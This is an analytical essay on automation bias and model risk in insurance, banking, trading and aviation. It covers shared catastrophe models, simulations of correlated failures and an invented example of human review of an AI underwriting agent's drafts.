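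This is strong evidence against full removal when the alternative is unaided judgement. It is much weaker evidence against replacing a complex model with a simple rule, because most of the rules that beat the experts in these studies were simple. The studies also covered tasks with many known outcomes, such as parole, where a formula can draw on thousands of released prisoners. Nobody has that many records of once-in-200-years storms, so these studies can't show whether an underwriter or a model judges them better.

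Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. If it predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that the person has just broken a leg, you should ignore the prediction. An underwriter who has seen that a factory's sprinklers don't work has similar grounds to overrule a pricing model. But people who are free to overrule a formula often do so without such evidence, as in the hotel-review experiments, where people using AI did worse than the AI alone. An insurer could let underwriters depart from the model only if they name a fact that the model lacks, since that is easier to verify than a feeling that the price is wrong.

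### When a simple rule is sturdier

In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that bank regulation had become too complex. They pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of its flight, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. They then looked at about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, before the crisis, and found that the leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets, with no adjustment for risk) distinguished the banks that later failed from the survivors better than the more complex risk-weighted ratio did.

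The statistical reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error:

Expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the error that comes from what a method leaves out. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the method to one limited set of data, when another set would have given a different answer. A complex model usually has less bias than a simple rule but more variance, because it must estimate more numbers from the same data. Variance shrinks as the amount of data grows, so the complex model is more accurate when there is plenty of data, but the simple rule is often more accurate when there is little.

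An optimisation method can need a great deal of data before it outperforms a simple rule. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared a standard method of choosing the best mix of investments with splitting the money equally. For 25 assets that behave like US shares, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before it could be expected to outperform the equal split.

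California's average was also a simple rule, and it did badly. In the invented example, the average after the fire is about $30 million, but its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance may have moved it, is about $20 million. The rule depended entirely on a short record of rare events, whereas a wildfire model at least uses other information, such as vegetation, slopes and building materials.

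Simple rules are more reliable when they don't depend on how often disasters happen. An insurer can add up the value of the houses it covers in one canyon, and a bank can add up its assets, without estimating a probability that nobody can estimate well. A cap on cover or a limit on leverage is therefore a better candidate to replace a complex model than an average of 20 years of losses.

But people adapt to simple rules too. If leverage were the only limit, a bank could raise its profits by swapping safe assets for risky ones, since both would need the same capital. Many of the banks that Haldane and Madouros studied faced no legal limit on leverage in 2006, so they had little reason to manage it. Leverage might predict failure less well once banks start managing it.

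The Basel Committee's standards require large banks to meet the risk-weighted requirement and also hold high-quality capital worth at least 3% of their total exposures. A bank with €1 trillion of exposures therefore needs at least €30 billion, even if its models rate those exposures as low-risk, and the largest banks need more. An insurer can similarly use its catastrophe model to price each house and a simple cap to limit how many houses it covers in one canyon, in case the prices are wrong.

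## What if a whole industry relies on the same model?

If every insurer buys the same catastrophe model, one error in it will hit all of them in the same year. This is true even if each insurer acted sensibly by buying the most accurate model available, training its underwriters to question it and holding some capital against its errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a market has 20 insurers and that any model has a 5% chance of containing an error bad enough to ruin a firm that relies on it. Each insurer's chance of ruin is 5% whether it shares a model or has its own. If the insurers use 20 separate models with unrelated errors, the chance that ten or more fail is about 1 in 90 million. If they share one model, the chance that all 20 fail is 5%.

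When one insurer fails, its competitors can take on its customers, but if they all fail, homeowners go unpaid unless taxpayers step in. Yet in this example, sharing a model doesn't change each firm's own risk, so no firm has much reason to choose a different one.

### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled home loans and sold claims on the pool in layers. The lowest layer absorbed the first losses, so investors in the top layer lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted together. The top layer's rating therefore depended on an estimate of how closely defaults were linked. A working party of actuaries lists over-reliance on one formula for modelling these links, the Gaussian copula, among the modelling failures that mattered in the crisis (Aggarwal, Beck and colleagues, 2015, *Model risk*).

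A hypothetical pool of 100 loans shows how much depends on that estimate. Each loan has a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are unrelated, the chance of such a loss is about 1 in 50 million. But defaults could be linked through house prices, which in this example fall across the country one time in 20. If 40% of borrowers default when prices fall and about 3% default otherwise, the average default rate is still 5%, but the top layer loses money about one time in 20. The real formula allowed for some link between defaults, but underestimating that link had the same kind of effect.

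Because the rating agencies used much the same models, this error affected investors everywhere. "The whole market went at the same time," J.B. Crozet, head of underwriting modelling at Amlin, told Leonard in *Blind Faith* (2015). Crozet also blames regulators for telling banks which model to use. Most rules required a rating rather than a particular model, but a bank had to satisfy the agency's model to get that rating.

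The rating models also changed the risk they measured because, as the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party notes, they contributed to a bubble that made the underlying loans more dangerous. Insurers' models can't make a hurricane more likely, although cheap cover may encourage people to build on the coast. Banks had also borrowed heavily, so a wider choice of rating models would probably have reduced the damage in 2008 but not prevented the crisis.

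### When a vendor revised its hurricane model

In February 2011 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a leading vendor of catastrophe models, released version 11 of its US hurricane model, which raised estimates of inland wind damage after RMS analysed billions of dollars in claims. Estimated losses rose by 20% to 100% for the portfolios RMS analysed, though estimates for some coastal areas fell, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011). Some Texas estimates doubled. The estimated once-in-100-years loss for the whole industry rose by around 50%, according to Intelligent Insurer's *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011).

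Hurricanes were no more dangerous than they had been in January, so either the insurers using the old version had all been underestimating their losses, or those adopting the new one would all overestimate them. Insurers often add a margin to a model's output to allow for such errors. In Bermuda, a centre of the reinsurance business, the average margin in 2011 was 16.3%, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk in Bermuda Report 2015* (2018). That was less than the smallest increase in RMS's range.

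An insurer whose estimated losses rise will usually want to cover less property in the affected areas, as a consultant explained in IA Magazine's *Model Mayhem*. Suppose an insurer limits its once-in-100-years loss to $500 million, and the model update raises its estimate to $750 million. It must cut its cover by a third or raise 50% more capital. One insurer cutting cover causes little trouble for anyone else, but if many do it at once in the same Texas counties, homeowners there will struggle to find insurance. Reinsurance will also become more expensive if the reinsurers use the same model.

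The reaction was milder than many had predicted. Insurers did not rush to adopt the new version, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011), and in Florida they could not use it to set premiums until a state commission had certified it. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012) quotes the head of an industry institute, who said the update "wasn't the driving factor" that many had expected in January's renewals. Large disasters in 2010 and 2011 also affected prices, so the model's effect is hard to isolate.

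When a revision reveals a shared error, insurers have months to compare the versions and adjust. If a hurricane had exposed the error first, they would have had to pay the claims with the capital they already held.

### More insurers now use only one model

Bermuda's regulator, the Bermuda Monetary Authority, surveys the models that insurers use to add up their exposure to disasters. Its *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) gives the latest figures, and *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) reproduces the earlier ones. The two main vendors of these models are RMS, now owned by Moody's, and AIR, now owned by Verisk.

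| Models an insurer uses | 2011 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR only | 6.1% | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| RMS only | 33.3% | 40.5% | 36.7% |
| Two or more | 60.6% | 40.5% | 13.3% |

The fall in the last row is large, although a few insurers can change these figures a lot. In 2023, 30.3% still used both models.

The market has become less uniform in one respect. In 2011 about 94% of these insurers used RMS, alone or with another model. In 2024, 63% used AIR, the most popular vendor. An error by the leading vendor would therefore reach a smaller share of insurers than before, but more of those it reached would have no second vendor's estimate to compare it with. About 35% of insurers license both models, so some already pay for a second estimate that they leave out when they add up their exposure. And 41.3% have built their own model.

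The regulator warns that if vendors underestimate losses, the whole industry's capital could suffer. Its figures suggest that the average insurer could absorb a fairly large error. The average loss in the worst 1% of years, after reinsurance, would use up 29.5% of capital, and a loss 50% higher would use up about 44%. But some insurers may have much less to spare, and the estimate holds only if reinsurers can still pay.

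### Why firms converge

A good catastrophe model is expensive to build but cheap to sell to additional customers, which favours a few large vendors. Vendors also concentrate on the places and perils that most customers want modelled. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit factories that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Widely used models left out claims from businesses whose suppliers had been flooded. The floods cost Lloyd's of London about $2 billion.

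Regulation can also make insurers more alike, even when its requirements improve each firm's model. Under Solvency II, the EU's capital rules for insurers, a firm may calculate its capital with its own model if the regulator approves it. The working party worries that supervisors will mostly scrutinise models that differ from what they expect. Insurers must also document their reasons, which discourages expert judgement that is hard to support with data. They must use the approved model in their main decisions, which leaves less room for another model.

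Official opinion can have the same effect. Crozet says a model had to follow the Japanese government's view of earthquake risk to sell in Japan. The government ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake around the country until one struck in March 2011.

Following the model is also personally safer for an underwriter. Leonard writes that nobody will criticise an underwriter for relying on a model, but one who quotes $6,000 to insure a house when the market's model suggests $4,000 loses the customer at once and may wait decades for the storm that justifies the higher price. People who build models face similar pressure. Consultants publish surveys of firms' assumptions about extreme losses, and a model builder with an unusual figure can avoid an argument by moving it towards the middle of the surveyed range.

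### How much does variety help?

Heinrich and colleagues simulated a market of insurers and reinsurers to see what happens when firms share models. They gave the market four regions and up to four models, which were equally accurate overall but each underestimated the risk in a different region. They ran the simulation 400 times for each number of models, with the same catastrophes in each set of runs, and counted mass failures, in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt.

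| Models in the market | Mass failures with the larger safety margin | Mass failures with half that margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 10,323 |

With the larger margin, going from one model to four reduced mass failures by 63%. The total number of bankruptcies hardly changed, so using more models mainly stopped firms from failing together. The number of uninsured risks was also about 50% higher with one model than with four, so more customers went without cover.

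But the safety margin mattered more. When insurers started with one model and the smaller margin, doubling the margin cut mass failures by 81%, while moving to four models cut them by 54%. A regulator that can't persuade insurers to use different models can therefore still greatly reduce mass failures by requiring more capital.

The simulation probably overstates the value of variety, because the researchers made each model err in a different region. Real vendors study many of the same storms and claims, and four models that all underestimate the risk on the same coast offer little protection. The simulated insurers also all charge the same market price. Real customers tend to choose the lowest price, so each house may end up with the insurer whose model underestimates its risk the most.

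### The Amlin and Oxford scorecard

The working party's 2015 scorecard lets an insurer estimate how much its modelling practices add to the risk that the whole market fails together. The insurer gives itself 0 to 5 on ten factors, with 5 the worst, and calculates:

Score = (sum of each factor's weight × its rating) / 5

The weights add up to 100, so the worst possible score is 100. The working party scored a fictional insurer in two successive years.

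| Factor | What the insurer measures | Weight | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Share of data from reliable, first-hand sources | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | Share of data without the detail the model needs | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | How evenly results depend on different models | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | Share of models chosen on scientific merit | 9 | 3 | 2 |
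| Model market | Share of models with fewer than three suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Autopilot process | Share of key figures that arrive too often for review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | Chance that a normal-looking decision gets a careful check | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of modelling process | Share of modelling under documented controls | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | How evenly the business is spread across risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
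| Market competition | Share of business where prices can fall over 30% below the technical price | 14 | 3 | 3 |

The weighted ratings add up to 308 in year 0, for a score of 61.6, and to 289 in year 1, for a score of 57.8.

Too few insurance markets have failed because of a model for anyone to derive the weights from past cases, so the working party combined three other sources. Experts gave their opinions over several rounds, seeing each other's answers in between. Researchers at Oxford simulated how much each factor affected the market and ran a pilot experiment on bias in underwriters' judgement. The exact weights make little difference to this example, where equal weights would lower the score from 60 to 56.

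About 60% of the fictional insurer's model information arrives too often for anyone to challenge it, so the autopilot factor is rated 3, which adds 6 points to the score. In Bermuda, about 15% of insurers updated their total exposure daily or continuously in 2024, and most of the rest did so quarterly. Most insurers there therefore have time to question the results of these updates.

The scorecard measures model diversity with normalised entropy, which is 1 when an insurer relies equally on all its models and 0 when it relies on only one:

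Normalised entropy = −(x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂ + … + xₙ ln xₙ) / ln n

Here n is the number of models and each x is one model's share of influence. The fictional insurer has three models, one five times as influential as each of the others, so the shares are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The calculation is (0.275 + 0.275 + 0.243) / 1.099, or about 0.72, which gives a rating of 3.

This measure has a serious weakness for this purpose because it captures only the variety within one firm. If every insurer relied equally on the same three models, each would get the best rating even though they would all share the same errors. An insurer that relied entirely on an unusual model of its own would get the worst rating, even though it made the market more varied. Entropy also treats two models built from the same data as if their errors were unrelated.

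There is also some reason to doubt the fictional insurer's improvement. Its model diversity did not change, and its largest type of risk grew from 62% to 75% of its business. The score fell mainly because new suppliers entered the market. A one-step change in a factor weighted 14 moves the score by 2.8 points, so one borderline rating could account for most of the 3.8-point fall.

The working party advises against using the score for regulation, for decisions or for comparing firms. It cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An insurer could improve its score by running two extra models and recording them as influential while still following the first. Sandberg, one of the Oxford researchers involved, writes in *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2015) that the score matters less than what a firm learns about its own processes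 while calculating it.

### What could an industry do?

Encouraging firms to use different models is the most direct remedy, but the number of models is a poor measure of success because separately built models can share the same errors. The working party describes a method of making software reliable by having separate teams write the same program. In practice, the teams made similar errors in the same places. A crude estimate that uses a different method can be a better check than a second sophisticated model. One of Crozet's colleagues estimated a possible terrorism loss on the back of an envelope and came close to an elaborate model's figure. The agreement was reassuring because the two methods had so little in common.

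Regulators can help by accepting estimates that differ from the market's when a firm can justify them. They shouldn't accept every difference, since an insurer might choose an unusual model in order to hold less capital. Oasis, a shared platform for catastrophe models supported by reinsurers, brokers and Lloyd's, addresses the supply of models by making it easier for small vendors to reach customers.

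A joint stress test would show how much the market could lose. The working party proposed that a regulator assume a major flaw in a major model and examine the effect on every insurer at once. For instance, the regulator could assume that one vendor's model predicts only half the true losses for the Gulf coast, have each insurer recalculate its claims, and check whether the reinsurers could pay them all. An insurer running its own test would miss a shortfall at its reinsurer, because it would assume that the reinsurer had only one large claim to pay.

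Such a test needs a loss estimate that doesn't come from the model in question. In 2007 Richard Trubshaw, an underwriter at Lloyd's, compared three estimates of the loss if a hurricane of the strongest category hit Houston. Trubshaw's group estimated at most $93 billion and Lloyd's disaster scenario came to $96 billion, but a leading vendor's model gave $42 billion. A test that used the vendor's figure would have missed more than half of the loss in the other two estimates.

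Disclosure is cheaper. Bermuda's survey, for example, identifies the vendors the market depends on, though it can't show whether their models share an error. The working party warns that firms may treat disclosure as a formality. Publishing each firm's detailed assumptions could make matters worse, since firms could copy one another more easily. Regulators can avoid this by collecting the details privately and publishing only totals.

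Of these remedies, the joint stress test seems the most urgent, because without it nobody knows how much capital or variety the market needs.

### Many banks and a few AI models

Central banks and regulators now have similar worries about AI. Kerbl (2025), in *Good AI, bad for banks?*, compared the assessments of five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England. The risks they raised most often included herding, dependence on a few suppliers, opaque models and cyberattacks.

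In October 2026 Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that firms relying on similar AI models could react in the same way, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). She added that most current uses involve limited autonomy. On 16 November Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised the same concern about traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

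Three US regulators have also asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed AI and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

If one bank uses an AI model to detect fraud and another uses the same model to assess borrowers, a mistake in one task may not appear in the other, but an outage or cyberattack at the supplier could stop both. ECB research published on 18 November found that common suppliers can expose firms to shared risks even when they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A second supplier helps with an outage, but it helps less with herding if both suppliers trained their models on much the same data.

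The available figures mostly measure how many firms use AI. For example, nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, but that figure doesn't cover how many use the same model or which decisions they use it for. ECB researchers called for better data and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

A survey like Bermuda's would be a good start, but it would miss models from different suppliers that make the same mistakes. Supervisors could test for shared mistakes by giving many banks' systems the same invented loan applications or market news and comparing the answers. If most of the systems wrongly approved the same loan, they would have found a shared error before it cost anyone money.

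## How should the setting decide the choice?

A pilot and a trader who have both stopped checking their automation need different remedies. The pilot may have a minute to respond, and practice could help save the aircraft in that time, while the trader's program can do its damage before anyone reads the screen. Six features of the setting explain most of these differences: how much time operators have to take over, how often they learn whether they were right, how expensive and realistic practice is, whether a manual fallback exists, who bears the loss, and whether many firms would fail together.

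### What each feature favours and rules out

Gawron (2019) points out in *Automation in Aviation* that an operator who takes over must notice the failure, understand the situation and then act. If those steps take longer than the failure takes to do its damage, neither training nor a clearer display will help. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so only an automatic limit could have kept the loss small. Even a quick supervisor who noticed the fault within three minutes and stopped it five minutes later would have left the firm with a loss of about $80 million.

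Training matters most when an operator has enough time to recover with practice but not without it. If a practised operator needs 20 seconds to recover and an unpractised one needs 90, practice changes the outcome only when the failure leaves between 20 and 90 seconds. Both would fail if they had five seconds and succeed if they had an hour.

Operators can learn when to distrust a machine only if they find out fairly often whether they were right. Frequent feedback also lets an employer measure their performance. On a test with 20 known faults and a pass mark of 15, an operator who catches half of all faults would wrongly pass about twice in 100 tests, and one who catches 90% would wrongly fail about once in 100. A claims department could collect 20 known faults in a few weeks, but a catastrophe underwriter may not meet that many in a career. When feedback is slow, judging people by results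 is unfair, and comparing independent estimates and holding capital are better suited because both work without anyone knowing the right answer.

Practice is worth paying for if it resembles the real failure and costs less than the harm it prevents. Retraining therefore suits settings that have a good simulator. If nobody knows the right answer, a course may mostly teach people to pass it, and an employer would do better to build practice into daily work. Cost can also rule out a sensible idea, such as moving long-haul pilots between fleets. CSET notes that few pilots train on more than one type of aircraft because it is expensive.

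Without a manual fallback, training is useful only if the operator can safely stop the process. An insurer can stop quoting for a day, but an airliner's crew need a way to keep flying. If people can neither stop the process nor continue by hand, the organisation can't remove the automation. It has to limit the loss or not run the process at all.

If outsiders bear most of the loss, the firm shouldn't decide alone how much skill to keep. The choice should also take into account who will be blamed. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

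Finally, a firm that trains its own operators does little about an error its competitors share. Capital, caps and joint stress tests are better suited to shared failures because they limit the damage even if nobody finds the error.

A lack of time or of a fallback can rule out a response completely, while slow feedback and expensive practice only reduce its value. Who bears the loss and how far a failure spreads mainly determine whether the firm should decide alone.

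### Two published frameworks

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. It treats the stages of a task separately, so a designer can automate most of the analysis and leave the choice of action to a person. The main criteria are the operator's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, and how easily the system fits with others.

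Designers try to predict complacency and loss of skill. The six features add what someone can do about them. For instance, a designer may foresee that an autopilot will erode hand-flying skills, but needs to know the price and quality of simulators to judge whether airlines can restore them. The 2000 criteria leave out shared failures and barely cover who pays, which is natural in a method for designing one system. The criteria are probably more useful as a checklist than as a forecast, given Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about such models.

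For one part of the problem, whether a person or a machine should detect failures, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a calculation. In simplified form, the better detector is the one with the lower value of:

Expected loss = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance of a failure, m is the chance that the detector misses it, and f is the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. M is the cost of a miss, and F is the cost of a false alarm.

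In an invented example, a pricing system fails on one day in 1,000. A missed failure costs $1 million, and a false alarm costs $10,000 in lost work. A person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of normal days. An automatic detector misses only 2% of failures but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days. The detector is better, with an expected loss of $120 a day compared with $210 for the person. If failures become ten times rarer, the person is better, with an expected loss of $30 a day compared with $102, because the detector's false alarms still cost about $100 a day. People tend to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, but this person would have to miss about 92% of them before the detector was better again.

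A failure that someone notices too late counts as a miss, so in electronic trading m is close to 1 for any human supervisor, however well trained.

CSET instead sorts the causes of automation bias into three groups: the user, the technical design and the organisation. This helps an investigator decide where to intervene, since users who misunderstand a system need training, while a confusing display needs redesign. But one accident can fit several groups. CSET uses Tesla's Autopilot to illustrate user causes, although the US road-safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla responded in December 2023 with a redesign rather than training, recalling two million cars for a software update that added alerts and checks.

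CSET's best example concerns two missile-defence systems with very similar automatic modes, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the Army's training relied on rote drills. In 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three people in total. In some of these incidents, an operator had confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target, so the system was not firing by itself.

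The Navy leaves more of the decision to people and teaches sailors that parts of Aegis may fail. Even so, in 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military one.

CSET's study does not cover time limits, workload or stress. That is a serious gap for anyone choosing a remedy, because a crew with ten minutes to spare might have read the display again. The comparison also shows that the six features narrow the choice but don't settle it. Both services had little time, good simulators and other people's lives at stake, and they still chose opposite policies.

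### Four settings compared

| Feature | Airline cockpit | Electronic trading | Catastrophe underwriting | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at handover | Usually seconds to minutes | Often under a second | Weeks or more, but often no signal | Hours to days |
| Feedback | Fast on handling, rare on failures | Fast on profits, rare on failures | One hurricane season a year | Weeks or months, if the insurer checks |
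| Practice | Expensive but realistic | Cheap, but people are too slow to use it | Cheap, but nobody knows the true answer | Cheap and realistic |
| Manual fallback | Flying by hand, with limits | Stopping, then trading slowly by hand | Partial: adding up insured property | Complete: reading the file |
| Who bears the loss | Crew, passengers, airline | The firm, then other traders | Owners, then policyholders or taxpayers | The insurer if it overpays, the claimant if it wrongly refuses |
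| Shared failures | Across one aircraft type | Across linked markets | Across users of one model | Across users of one vendor's software |
| Responses that fit | Retraining and redesign, with two pilots | Automatic loss limits | Independent estimates, caps and capital | Divided work and random checks |

Pilots often have enough time in the cockpit to use a skill but not enough to relearn it. They also have a real fallback and good simulators, so retraining is worthwhile, particularly for navigation and diagnosis. Redesign should handle the faults that leave pilots too little time to respond, as flight envelope protection does. Accepting the loss of skill is hard to defend because passengers bear so much of the harm.

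Actual choices differ from this mainly because of cost. Under the FAA's non-binding circular, each pilot is responsible for being "fully capable" of flying by hand, but an airline pays for practice every month to prevent an accident it may never have.

Competition affects the design of aircraft too. The FAA's human-factors design standard allows automation only if it improves performance without reducing human involvement or awareness. Taken literally, that would rule out most autopilots. A manufacturer is more likely to use criteria like those Edwards published in 1977, which Gawron quotes: engineering feasibility, cost benefit, reliability, accuracy and commercial competition. None of the five concerns the operator. Edwards knew this was a problem, and the accompanying questions for designers covered how occasional practice affects manual skill and whether a sudden handover degrades control.

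The European regulator, EASA, has so far resisted commercial pressure to allow single-pilot cruising. It plans to concentrate on new cockpit technology in flights that still have two pilots, and would consider other arrangements only after the technology had been shown to help there. This is the right order, because the second pilot remains as a fallback while EASA gathers the evidence.

Electronic trading is the easiest of the four to decide, because only pre-trade limits and automatic cutoffs act fast enough. Training still helps after the cutoff, when someone must sell the unwanted shares without moving the price too far. Automatic limits also matter because failures spread. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) notes that algorithmic trading firms link fragmented markets and can significantly affect prices and liquidity.

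UK rules largely follow this logic. They require firms to test algorithms with trading venues, simulate extreme but plausible markets, and maintain a kill switch that immediately withdraws unexecuted orders, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. A kill switch doesn't reverse completed trades, though, so on its own it would have left Knight with whatever it had already bought.

The FCA found that governance had generally improved since its 2018 review but remained uneven. Reed Smith's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* lists unclear ownership of trade controls, inconsistent testing records and varying technical knowledge among compliance staff. Unclear ownership is the most worrying because it could leave a limit unconnected to the trading software, as happened at Knight. Firms compete on speed, and each extra check before an order adds a little delay.

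Catastrophe underwriters have plenty of time but often no signal that the model is wrong. They should therefore make independent estimates routinely, since nothing will prompt them to do so. Retraining deserves less money here than in aviation, while caps on cover and extra capital matter more, particularly when many insurers use the same model.

Competition and fear of blame both push underwriters back towards relying on the model. An insurer facing competition can keep a cap on its cover in one area more easily than a surcharge for model error, because it can match the market's price for each house and stop selling there once it reaches the cap. The insurer still loses some sales, and a manager with a growth target will want to raise the cap.

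In insurance claims, reviewers can practise on realistic cases and always read the file, and most decisions can wait. The insurer could therefore use almost any of the five responses, and its choice should depend on who bears the loss. If the software wrongly pays a small claim, the insurer loses a little money and can reasonably accept that. If the software wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant loses money and the insurer saves it, so the insurer has little incentive to look for the mistake. A person should therefore read refusals properly, and a regulator should check a random sample of them.

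The UK Post Office scandal was an extreme case of this imbalance. CSET recounts that a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. People accepted the system's errors despite substantial contrary evidence. The Post Office could have taken as long as it needed to question the figures, so neither time pressure nor the lack of a fallback explains what happened.

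### Which responses combine well, and which conflict?

Redesign can make training useful. In the earlier example, the failure left five seconds to respond, but even the practised operator needed 20. A warning 20 seconds earlier would leave 25, enough for the practised operator but not for the unpractised one. The airline would have to pay for both the warning and the practice, since neither would be enough by itself.

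Loss limits combine well with independent judgement. An underwriter who disagrees with the model can take a week to investigate if a cap limits how much cover the firm sells in the meantime. Working a random sample of cases by hand is also useful, because it gives the operator practice, tests the automation and keeps the fallback in use. But its effect on attention may wear off. Gawron cites a 1991 experiment with 24 students in which adjusting the automation to the operator's workload improved performance significantly only in the early trials. Employers should therefore keep measuring what reviewers catch, even if the first month goes well.

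The most persistent conflict is between improving the automation and keeping people in practice. Managers will be tempted to cut the practice budget whenever the automation improves, and for low-value tasks they may be right to do so.

Better warnings can also weaken a crew's habit of checking for themselves. Designers can build alerts only for failures they have thought of, and an alert may be off when the crew need it. Gawron describes a DC-9 that crashed at Charlotte in July 1994 after meeting severe wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The aircraft's wind-shear warning was suppressed at the time because the flaps were moving. In such a case, a crew trained to treat silence as an all-clear would be worse off than a crew with no warning system.

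People cannot properly sign off on automated work that arrives faster than they can read it. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot operators had to confirm each attack, and their confirmation became routine. CSET quotes a researcher who said that such a system, in the hands of inadequately trained staff, is "de facto a fully automated system". A firm whose sign-offs have become routine in this way has accepted the harm from over-reliance without admitting it, and has probably not set the limits that would make that harm tolerable.

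Automatic limits can also conflict with the operator's authority. Airbus sets hard limits that pilots can't exceed, while Boeing traditionally warns pilots but lets them override the limits. A hard limit is better only if the pilot is more likely than the automation to be wrong, which neither manufacturer can know in advance for a given flight. CSET thinks both approaches can work if the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them clearly. It also argues that MCAS may have violated Boeing's principle of designing around pilots' past training.

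### An order of questions

A firm or regulator can put the features in an order that eliminates useless responses before anyone pays for them.

1. Can a person act before the failure does its damage? If not, limit the loss automatically. If no limit would work and the loss would be unacceptable, don't run the process.
2. Would that person know that something had failed? If not, schedule independent estimates or random checks.
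3. What would the person do next? If there is no manual fallback and no safe way to stop, create one before paying for training.
4. Can people practise this realistically for less than the skill is worth? If so, train them. If not, build practice into the work, or accept the loss of skill and tighten the limits.
5. Who pays if it goes wrong? If it is mostly outsiders, a regulator should set a minimum standard and test it.
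6. Would other firms fail at the same time? If so, add capital, caps and a joint stress test.

In an invented example, an AI agent prepares underwriting decisions for commercial buildings. It reads the broker's documents, extracts details such as the address and roof type, runs the catastrophe model and drafts a price. An underwriter approves each draft. The underwriter receives 40 files a day, and reading one properly takes half an hour.

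Each quote can wait until the afternoon, but an underwriter can't properly review 40 files in a seven-hour day, because reading them would take 20 hours. If ten of the files are for large buildings, the underwriter can read those in five hours and spend the other two reading four of the 30 small ones, chosen at random. The insurer should say openly that the remaining 26 are approved unread, and set a maximum size for them.

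The underwriter may see no sign of an error, since a draft with the wrong roof type looks as tidy as a correct one. Reading files at random is another way to find errors. If a reader catches 80% of errors, a recurring mistake in small files will affect about nine of them, on average, before someone catches it. If no small building is insured for more than $1 million, those nine files would contain at most about $9 million of badly priced cover. For large files, the underwriter should estimate a price from the documents before seeing the agent's price.

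The fallback is to price a file by hand, a skill the underwriter keeps by doing it every day. Old files offer cheap, realistic practice at finding wrong addresses and roof types but little practice at judging a rare storm, so the insurer also needs a cap on total cover in each area. The cap must not depend on details the agent extracted, because if the agent puts 50 coastal warehouses in the wrong town, a cap that uses those addresses will also be wrong.

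The insurer's owners bear most of the loss from low prices, but customers bear the loss if the agent wrongly leads the insurer to refuse them. A person should therefore read refusals too. This underwriter doesn't have enough hours to do that, so the insurer would have to hire someone, accept fewer files or stop the agent from refusing anyone. If other insurers use the same agent and the same catastrophe model, the regulator has a reason to test them together.

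In a year of 220 working days, the underwriter will read 880 small files. If none contained an error, the insurer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 small file in 235 was wrong, allowing for errors that readers miss. That could still mean 28 wrong files a year. The result might justify a slightly higher size limit for unread files, but not an end to the random reading. That reading would be the underwriter's best chance of noticing if a software change by the agent's supplier introduced a new error.
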